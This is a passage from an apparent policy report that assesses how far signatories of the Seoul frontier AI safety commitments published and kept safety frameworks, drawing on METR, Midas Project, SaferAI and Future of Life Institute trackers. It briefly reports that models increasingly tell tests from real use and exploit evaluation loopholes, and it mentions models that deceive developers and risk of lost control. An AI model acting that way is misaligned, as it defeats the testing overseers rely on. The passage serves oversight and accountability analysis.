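A regulator with few staff might one day use these tools to test a model whose developer has promised certain safeguards, which could provide some evidence of whether the developer has kept that promise. But the declaration does not give the Commons the task of collecting company frameworks or comparing them with the Seoul text.

The week's other official meetings dealt with different subjects. Ministers and officials from 44 countries met as the council of the Global Partnership on AI and renewed their support for the OECD's principles on responsible AI. Modi chaired a roundtable of chief executives, and The Asia Group reported that the leaders' talks with American technology companies covered investment, joint research and supply chains. Fifteen research institutions, several from Africa and Latin America, launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy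 AI to work on safety research suited to developing countries.

DGA Group reports that the severe risks behind the Seoul commitments (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems) were discussed a lot at side events that week, but that political and industry leaders said very little about them in public. The programme had more than 500 sessions, so at least one probably touched on safety frameworks, but no published account describes a session that produced findings on the signatories.

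### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The nearest thing to an official stocktaking was the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of scientists published in the month of the summit (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 had started the series to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the new edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila ran the secretariat. In a foreword, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to the summit, where the report would be showcased.

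The report therefore had an official mandate and named authors, unlike any other document on this subject at the summit. As with the first edition, however, its mandate was to synthesise research, not to judge whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments.

The main finding on company frameworks is that 12 companies "published or updated" one in 2025. The authors present this as an expansion of industry commitments and add that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. They give the headline figure without adding that twenty companies had promised a framework, so a minister could take it as good news without that context.

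It is also unclear what the figure counts. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that at least 12 companies "now have" frameworks. The summary of that update in the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) says that 12 companies published theirs in 2025. A company that published in 2024 and changed nothing afterwards would count under the first description but not the second. The difference hardly matters in a survey of the field, but a reviewer deciding which companies had met a deadline would have to settle it. The Australian summary also says that implementation "can be mixed", which is a comment on adherence by companies in general.

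Some of the report's evidence would still help a reviewer. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Paragraph III of the Seoul text calls for this kind of response. The report also warns that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could run every test its framework requires and still miss a model that had crossed a threshold, so records of those tests would show adherence but provide little evidence of safety.

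Turning the report into a formal review of compliance would require different rules for company reviewers as well as an extra table of names. Nine Seoul signatories, including Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and OpenAI, were among the industry reviewers of the draft. This is sensible for a survey of research, since the companies can correct errors about their own systems, and the writing team kept full discretion over the content. A compliance review would assess those same companies, so its rules would have to limit them to answering findings about themselves. The scientists might also not want the job. Governments that disagree about regulation can all nominate advisers to a survey of evidence, but some might withdraw if it began to grade their companies.

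### The case for India's agenda

In December 2025, two months before the summit, the Indian minister Jitin Prasada said that people should judge it by the lives it improved rather than by the number of declarations, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2025). After the summit, a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) described an effort to move the debate from a narrow focus on safety towards development and deployment.

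The evidence for a gap in access is strong. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most governments at the summit had no frontier developer to supervise, but they had hospitals, schools and farms that might benefit from AI, and languages that existing models handle badly. Singh and colleagues argue that earlier summits left out the questions that matter most to these countries, such as who controls computing power and whether AI tools reach poorer users. They regard the broad endorsement of the declaration as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. Brookings adds that much of the world fears being excluded from AI by economic and regulatory barriers or by systems that do not fit local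 needs.

Critics think the summit's agenda fitted poorly with what developers said there. IAPS notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AI with general human-level abilities might arrive within five years. Altman also revived the idea of an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAPS considered the declaration mild by comparison and thought it drew largely on the language of past UN resolutions. DGA Group expects safety researchers to focus more on other meetings, including some with Chinese but no American delegations.

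The case for development is a convincing reason to widen the agenda but a less convincing one to leave the old pledges unchecked, because countries without a frontier developer arguably have the most use for a list of published frameworks. A severe AI accident or attack would harm them like anyone else, but their governments lack the claim to a company's confidential details that its home government has, so they must rely on what the company publishes.

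Vaishnaw had linked AI safety to inclusion in the Global South in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*. The foreword says that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and assigns India a key role in global safety efforts. It also draws attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a particular precaution if its model reaches a particular level. The Seoul frameworks consist largely of such commitments, but the New Delhi commitments, which Vaishnaw also announced, contain none.

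### Plans for Geneva

On the last full day of official business in New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider outlined his country's early thinking about the next summit. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) said that the Swiss would "build on the outcomes" of the earlier summits, naming Seoul among them. He said they had not yet decided on a focus and would try not to duplicate processes that already work. "Build on" could include checking whether companies kept their promises, or it could mean only that the hosts will read the earlier declarations.

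The later plans do not settle the matter, because neither the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) nor Swiss OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions a review of earlier pledges. The Federal Council's announcement, published in August 2026, sets two priorities, using AI for prosperity and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. "Safe" has therefore returned to the official language. The council wants partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit". It also promises that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes, which would matter if a signatory helped to pay for a summit that reviewed its record.

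The plans could still change, because OFCOM describes the framework as open to developments and has invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory events. Some of the advice so far concerns follow-up. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report on one consultation, recommends a few practical results backed by a credible follow-up mechanism. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop that asked participants from five regions what accountability mechanisms would make the summit's commitments meaningful. Both mainly concern what the Geneva summit itself will produce.

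More ambitiously, Singh and colleagues suggest creating an institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently for the whole world. It could provide the technical access needed to review adherence. But it would face American opposition to global governance, and Schneider has said that no single institution can handle AI's effects on society. He compared the task to regulating engines, which countries have done for two centuries through thousands of separate technical and legal rules.

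The companies that joined in New Delhi are due to publish their insights on AI use by the time the Geneva summit opens. As in Paris, setting the deadline at the summit itself leaves little time to check late submissions. DGA Group reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit. Of the two Seoul signatories based there, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, only G42 appears on METR's list of published frameworks.

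## Independent counts of who published a framework

Neither summit recorded which companies had kept their promise, so the only running counts come from two non-profits. The Midas Project, a technology-industry watchdog, graded the signatories in February 2025 and found that six companies had done everything they promised. METR, which evaluates AI models, keeps an index of published frameworks that was available to officials in New Delhi, and it found twelve. Both figures can be right because the two organisations counted different groups of companies and applied different tests.

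### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, eight days after the Paris summit closed. The tracker covered the sixteen original signatories and treated 10 February, the summit's opening day, as the deadline.

Midas judged that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul promise. It also gave letter grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's B-. Six companies received an F.

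A company could therefore include every component and still get a mediocre grade. Midas found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

The tracker had a named reviewer, took its main criterion from the Seoul promise and published a finding for each company. It lacked only an official mandate, and was closer to a formal review than anything the summit hosts produced. The basis for the letter grades is less clear from the press release, which has no marking scheme and refers readers to the tracker's website for details of each rating.

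One official body, the UN agency ITU, did use the results. In its 2025 governance report, it counted six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and the other six as failures. It gave the number of signatories as sixteen, although the British government page it cited had listed twenty since 7 February. It also said six companies had "fully met the commitments", which goes further than the evidence, because Midas assessed only what companies had made public. A reader could easily conclude that six companies were known to be following all eight paragraphs.

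### METR's list

METR checks only whether a company has published a framework for managing severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to each document and warns that listing a framework "should not be considered an endorsement" of its substance.

In late 2025 the list contained twelve frameworks. METR named six other signatories that had published nothing, and described IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices but had not written a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre.

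Even this simple test requires judgement. In its March 2025 report, METR called the IBM and Samsung papers "similar documents" published in response to the commitments, but did not count them among the twelve. Leaving out IBM is easy to justify because, in the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

The same phrase makes it harder to justify including Cohere, whose framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR observed that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks specific to their fields rather than catastrophes. It found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia.

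In March 2025, someone counting the published frameworks could have arrived at anywhere from ten to fourteen, depending on how strict they were. The lowest count leaves out Cohere's framework and xAI's, which was still a draft, while the highest includes both, along with IBM's and Samsung's papers. Six other signatories would not have counted under any standard because they had published nothing to classify.

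METR also listed the same twelve companies in December 2025 as in its March report. None of the signatories that had missed the Paris deadline produced a framework that METR recognised in those nine months. Some may have been working on one, but they had no new deadline after the summit.

### Reconciling the two counts

METR's count of twelve is higher than Midas's count of six partly because METR included four late signatories that Midas left out. Of these, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not. Among the original sixteen companies, METR lists ten frameworks, still four more than the six that Midas found complete.

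| | METR, all twenty signatories | METR, original sixteen only | Midas, original sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework published | 12 | 10 | 6 complete, 4 partial |
| Document of another kind | 2 | 2 | 6 fell short (this row and the next) |
| Nothing published | 6 | 4 | |

The six complete and four partial cases in the Midas count add up to METR's ten. The six that fell short would then be IBM, Samsung and the four original signatories that had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Midas also gave six F grades.

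The totals alone do not prove that the groups contain the same companies. Midas's press release names only three of the ten companies that fell short in some way, and the ITU names none. If Midas had given IBM partial credit and failed xAI outright, the totals would be the same.

In its March 2025 report, METR checked each framework for nine elements, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Among the original sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft had all nine. Amazon and Meta each lacked one, Naver and xAI lacked four, and Cohere lacked six. Midas put Meta among the companies that fell short, so its six complete cases were probably Amazon and the five companies with all nine elements. Its four partial cases would then be Meta, Naver, xAI and Cohere. This is an educated guess, because METR's nine elements are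 not the components Midas used.

METR compiled its late-2025 list months after Midas announced its grades. But METR's March 2025 list, which came only a few weeks after the Midas results, has the same twelve companies, so the different dates matter less than they might seem to.

### The twenty signatories

The table below combines METR's classification from late 2025 with any later versions that a company or METR has published. The dates of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta revisions come from the Future of Life Institute (2025). "By March 2025" means the document appears in METR's report of that month.

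| Signatory | Document | First published | Latest known revision | Status on METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 10 February 2025 | – | Published |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 | Published |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | – | Published |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | – | Published |
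| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | By May 2024 | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Published |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | – | Published |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Version 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Published |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | – | Published |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | – | Published |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | – | Published |
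| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | By May 2024 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Published |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later renamed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 10 February 2025 as a draft, 20 August 2025 in full | 30 June 2026 | Published |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | By March 2025 | – | Other document |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework, for on-device AI | By March 2025 | – | Other document |
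| 01.AI | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Inflection AI | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| MiniMax | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Mistral AI | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | Nothing published |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | – | – | Nothing published |

There is less evidence for 2026, so the table could miss a framework that one of the last eight companies published that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper presented in June 2026, counted eight signatories without a framework, but that figure matches METR's count from December 2025 and probably comes from it. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral AI last for safety among the companies it graded. This suggests that Mistral had not improved much, although it could have published a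 framework and still ranked last.

Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). The same paper reports that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had published one.

The Chinese companies had a framework they could adopt. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released it for other developers in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

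Chinese rules may explain part of the gap. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Because companies in China already report to a regulator, they may see less reason to publish a separate document. But according to the paper, the existing rules mainly address content and information security, not catastrophic risk. A filing with a regulator would also not fulfil the Seoul promise, since the companies had promised to publish. The paper also cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation, so the reluctance to publish extends well beyond the three signatories.

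### xAI's draft

xAI met the deadline with an unfinished document. xAI (2025) produced a "Risk Management Framework (Draft)" dated 10 February 2025, the day the promise fell due. A second copy, dated 20 February, runs to eight pages and leaves the most important decisions for later.

In that copy, xAI proposed to test its models on benchmarks and to consider its safeguards adequate only if the scores stayed within set thresholds. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent on average in their own specialisms, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4 per cent. The draft gives the threshold for this test as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example, and has similar placeholders for the other benchmarks. xAI wrote that it would set the real thresholds in a future version.

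The draft was also meant for "future models not currently in development", so it covered no model that xAI had released or was building at the deadline.

METR included the draft among its twelve frameworks in March 2025, with "(Draft)" in the title, and listed xAI among the companies with capability thresholds. Midas listed xAI among the companies that had not fulfilled every component. Each decision is reasonable for the test that group applied. xAI had published a document about severe risks, which is enough for a count of publications. But paragraph II of the Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds, and a percentage left as "X" does not set one, so a reviewer checking adequacy should have rejected the draft.

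xAI had promised an updated version within three months. Midas noticed when that period ran out on 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The technology site TechCrunch also covered the missed deadline, in an article that 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes. Both news reports wrongly placed the Seoul summit in February 2025. The episode shows the practical value of a watchdog, since no government had taken on the job of following up a date that xAI had set for itself.

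xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, more than six months after the draft. It sets two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The draft had given the same MASK figure as an example. xAI dropped the draft's proposed thresholds for the virology test and the other benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, but planned to add more thresholds later.

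METR's total was twelve when xAI had only a draft framework, and it stayed at twelve after xAI finished the framework. xAI issued another version under a new name on 31 December 2025, then replaced it with a framework effective from 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

### How far to trust the trackers

The trackers are reliable enough on whether a company has published a framework. Anyone can open METR's links and confirm that the documents exist, and the Midas totals match METR's if late signatories are excluded and partial cases count as published. Proving that a company has published nothing is harder, but a signatory wrongly listed as not having published would have an obvious reason to send METR a link.

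Keeping the record up to date is more difficult. Midas and METR are small organisations with other work to do, and neither is obliged to maintain a register. Midas announced grades for sixteen companies twelve days after the British government had extended its list to twenty. METR's late-2025 list marks later revisions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but none for Meta, although the Future of Life Institute had recorded a version 1.1 of Meta's framework from July. The ITU repeated the February result in a report, though the report's other web references date from as late as June 2025. Either no company had changed category by then, or the tracker had not been updated.

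Frequent revisions make the task harder. By November 2026, METR listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from that year, so one entry for Anthropic in a count of frameworks covers nine different texts. METR's archive of old versions may be more useful than its total, because an outsider checking a particular model launch first needs to know which version was in force that day.

The trackers also choose their own criteria. In 2023 METR introduced the idea of the policies it now lists, and it worked with Anthropic on the first one. It still offers to help developers who are considering a framework. METR benefits if the format appears widely accepted, but the conflict of interest is mild because it does not grade the documents.

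The conflict of interest is greater at SaferAI, a risk management organisation. Campos (2025), who founded SaferAI, said in *The EU Code of Practice* that it had co-written G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues, who also work there, later assessed all twelve published frameworks, including G42's. Few people know these documents well enough to judge them, and some of those people helped write them. A government reviewer would probably have to recruit from the same group, but it could require recruits to declare their interests and bar them from assessing frameworks they helped write.

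Neither tracker can establish adherence, because the companies hold the relevant test records. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, or were working towards similar frameworks, about the status of their own frameworks. The options ranged from no published framework to one that was "published & substantially implemented". Unlike a count of documents, this question separates companies that have only written a framework from those that use one, but the companies' answers are self-reported.

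## Independent grades for what the frameworks say

METR counted xAI's unfinished draft and Anthropic's policy equally, because it recorded only that each document existed. Judging adequacy (whether a framework contains what the company promised at Seoul) requires reading and marking the text. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, the risk management organisation, marked all twelve published frameworks in a December 2025 study. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading AI companies more broadly, based partly on their frameworks. Neither organisation marked against the eight Seoul paragraphs, so a low grade from either does not in itself mean that a company broke its promise.

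### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues divided risk management into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds the dangers its models could pose. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model is near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what outsiders learn about them. The four dimensions contain 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

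Each framework received one of seven marks on each criterion:

- 0%: no mention
- 10%: a bare acknowledgement
- 25%: a partial treatment with few details
- 50%: a structured approach with important gaps
- 75%: substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90%: comprehensive detail
- 100%: the highest possible standard

Firm promises, such as "we will", earned more marks than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". For some criteria, a company could earn marks in either of two ways, such as through rigorous internal testing or rigorous external testing, and the researchers counted whichever scored higher.

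One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Each of the 780 scores came with reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
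| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
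| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, as the last row shows. It could have a board risk committee like OpenAI's or Naver's, a yearly external audit like G42's, safety drills like Nvidia's and a testing schedule like Anthropic's. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considered leaders in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

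The 54% figure is the most useful in the study, because a company can hardly call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already published it. But it is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve marks on every criterion also selects any that the researchers set too high. The researchers add that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

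The gap between the median and the combined score is widest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power but mostly have not. For risk analysis, even the combined score is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good ways to analyze the risks of advanced AI.

### One criterion, two frameworks

One criterion is whether a company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. This limit could be a number of deaths from biological risks, a financial loss from cyberattacks, or a description of an event the company must prevent.

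Meta scored 75%, the highest mark on this criterion. Its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes Meta must try to prevent in each area, including "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". People could disagree about how much damage counts as widespread, but they would know what kind of event Meta means.

Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its framework ties its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". The company also sets no limit for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. xAI scored 50%. It gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for loss of control over a model.

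This criterion is close to paragraph II of the Seoul text, under which companies give specific examples of intolerable situations. Meta's list does almost exactly that. A reviewer applying the Seoul text might grade Google DeepMind higher than SaferAI did, because Google DeepMind's framework describes capability levels, which earned it 25% on a related criterion.

SaferAI's next criterion is much harder to meet because companies must define acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability, for example a yearly chance of no more than one in 100,000 that a model contributes to a thousand deaths. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI put numbers on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Paragraph II does not require companies to define risk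 this way, since they may base their thresholds on model capabilities alone.

### The grades and the Seoul text

The four dimensions correspond roughly to the Seoul paragraphs, but each includes criteria that go further.

| SaferAI dimension | Nearest Seoul paragraphs | A criterion that goes further | Scores on that criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | I (assessing risks) | A process for finding kinds of risk not yet on the company's list | 10% or less for all twelve |
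| Risk analysis and evaluation | II (thresholds), IV (when to halt) | Acceptable risk stated as severity and probability | 10% or less for all twelve |
| Risk treatment | III (mitigations), parts of I and II (testing and monitoring) | A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for all twelve |
| Risk governance | VI (roles and resources), VII (transparency), VIII (outside involvement) | A dedicated executive risk officer | Median of 0% |

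Paragraph V, on continued investment and emerging best practice, has no close counterpart in SaferAI's criteria. A company could honour Paragraph VIII by disclosing that it involves no outsiders, and still score zero on SaferAI's criteria for external review. A company would also lose marks for copying the phrase "as appropriate" from the Seoul text into its framework, because SaferAI marks down discretionary language.

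A median score of 18% does not mean that the typical company kept less than a fifth of its promise. In March 2025, METR found all nine of the elements it looked for in Google DeepMind's framework, which SaferAI later scored at 20%. METR checked whether each element was present, while SaferAI used a much longer list and judged how fully and firmly the company had committed to each item. Google DeepMind also revised its framework between the two assessments.

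The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals for judging adequacy, because some criteria closely match what companies promised. The frameworks did best on paragraph VI. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model, while xAI and Cohere scored 10%.

Scores for security, part of paragraph III, varied more. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI and Naver scored zero. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Naver's framework contained no security measures. Paragraph III specifically covers protecting unreleased model weights, so both frameworks fall short of the Seoul text as well as SaferAI's higher standard.

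Paragraph IV contains the strongest Seoul promise, to stop if a company cannot keep risk below its threshold. On SaferAI's matching criterion, four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI committed to halting development at its most dangerous capability level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which leaves the decision open. SaferAI's standard is only slightly stricter than the Seoul text, so these scores are fair evidence that many frameworks were weak on this promise.

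These are marks for 2025 documents. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. It has 37 indicators in six domains, which range from current harms to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey of about 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) answered.

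Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded the domains that suited their knowledge and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged those results for an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but still received a D-, only one step below xAI, partly because the reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams. The reviewers criticised xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because the company had named neither a decision-maker nor a body to oversee its decisions.

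Anthropic and OpenAI lead both this domain and SaferAI's table, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The institute's own panel decided the grades, but it used SaferAI's indicators for the domain and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied. SaferAI placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the panel placed it behind. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to marking only the framework, in which Meta made firmer commitments, while other graders also consider research and information published about each model.

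One of the Index's ten indicators under information sharing covers the Seoul commitments. It has no grade of its own because the reviewers graded the domain as a whole. The institute says this indicator measures "adherence", but it records only whether a company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has implemented that framework.

Seven of the nine companies had signed. Five of them had published a framework, while Z.ai and Mistral AI had not. The institute marked the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

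These marks for implementation depend heavily on the companies' own answers. Those for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI match what each company reported in the survey. Google DeepMind reported full implementation but received the lower mark "in progress", and the entry gives no reason. In 2025 xAI reported substantial implementation, and the institute recorded it. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and its mark fell to "in progress". It had also revised its framework by then, which may have contributed to the lower mark.

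### Why Z.ai's mark changed

In a November 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai as a signatory of the Seoul commitments with a published framework and implementation in progress. METR's list from about the same time placed the company, under the name Zhipu AI, among the six signatories with no framework. By July 2026, the institute had also marked the framework as unpublished.

The full report behind the November sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), explains the contradiction. Published that December, it has two extra sentences in the same entry, which attribute the mark to Z.ai's survey response and add that "no public framework is found online". Its chapter on safety frameworks also lists Z.ai among the companies without one. The institute had therefore looked for the document and not found it, but the November sheet left this out and presented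 the company's answer as fact.

In the 2026 survey, Z.ai changed its answer to the same question to "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and the institute changed its mark accordingly. Z.ai had apparently never published a framework, since neither METR nor the institute had found one in 2025.

No published source explains why Z.ai first answered as it did. It may have had an unpublished framework. Every available answer except "no official Safety Framework published" assumed a published one, and that answer, though accurate, would have left out the company's internal work. The institute's advice in the 2025 edition fits this explanation, since it urged Z.ai to "publicize" its full framework but told DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to "establish and publish" one. Z.ai may also have simply misread the question.

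An internal framework would not have fulfilled the Seoul promise, but it might still have been useful. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI, which had published a framework, reported no written requirement to notify any outside body.

The error had little visible effect on the grades. The panel gave Z.ai a D- for its framework in both editions. Z.ai's grade for information sharing fell from a C- to a D, but that grade covers ten indicators and the panel's membership had changed, so the correction may not have contributed to the drop.

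The episode is more worrying for claims that are harder to check. Anyone can search for a published framework, and the institute caught this mistake within weeks. Outsiders cannot as easily confirm that Anthropic or Meta has most of the policies in its framework in operation, yet those marks come from the same survey question. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It could at least have required a link from any company claiming to have published a framework, and shown self-reported implementation separately from facts its staff had confirmed.

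### Objections to the grades

Companies could fairly object that the graders hold them to standards they never accepted. Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose an aspirational standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other high-risk industries. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their reply is a good defence of the study as a measure of risk management, but a low score is still not evidence that a company broke a promise, and the researchers do not claim that it is.

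Wang and colleagues kept closer to what companies had promised when they scored the 2023 White House pledges. They built their rubric around the pledges and looked for public evidence that companies had acted on them. Scores ran from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The top six, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. OpenAI's 83% does not conflict with its 33% from SaferAI, which graded a document against a demanding outside standard.

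A reviewer could build a similar rubric from the eight Seoul paragraphs, but would face the same difficulties. Wang and colleagues were working with vaguely worded pledges, and they found that public information left much doubt about what companies had done. A low score could mean that a company had done little or that it had disclosed little. Like the Seoul commitments, those pledges were designed without a mechanism to monitor them or inform the public about them, and the researchers trace part of the problem to that omission.

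SaferAI's marks also depend on what companies choose to write down, so a cautious company with a short framework could score below a careless one with a long framework. Stelling and colleagues answer that their criteria cover practices a company should document publicly, but they concede that good documents can hide poor conduct. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits) despite committing to share evaluation results.

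The weights are also open to challenge, because no formula determines how much a board committee should count relative to a security measure. As a rough test, leaving governance out of SaferAI's table and averaging the other three dimensions moves OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 33% to 29%, and drops G42 from third place to fifth. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. The finding that scores are generally low is more robust, because no company reached 50% in any dimension. Reweighting the four dimensions could not lift any company to 50% overall, although changing the weights within a dimension might.

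G42's position also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the researchers disclose in the study. They gave G42 90% for its external audits and 90% for its management risk committee, both practices that SaferAI favours and may well have suggested. Even if every mark is fair, G42 had help from people who knew what good answers would look like, though it still scored only 24% overall.

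The most serious objection to the Index is that its publisher campaigns on AI policy. In October 2025 the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It then made endorsing that statement one of the Index's indicators under information sharing, where another indicator is answering the institute's own survey. So a company can gain credit for supporting the institute's campaign or cooperating with its research, neither of which is part of the Seoul commitments.

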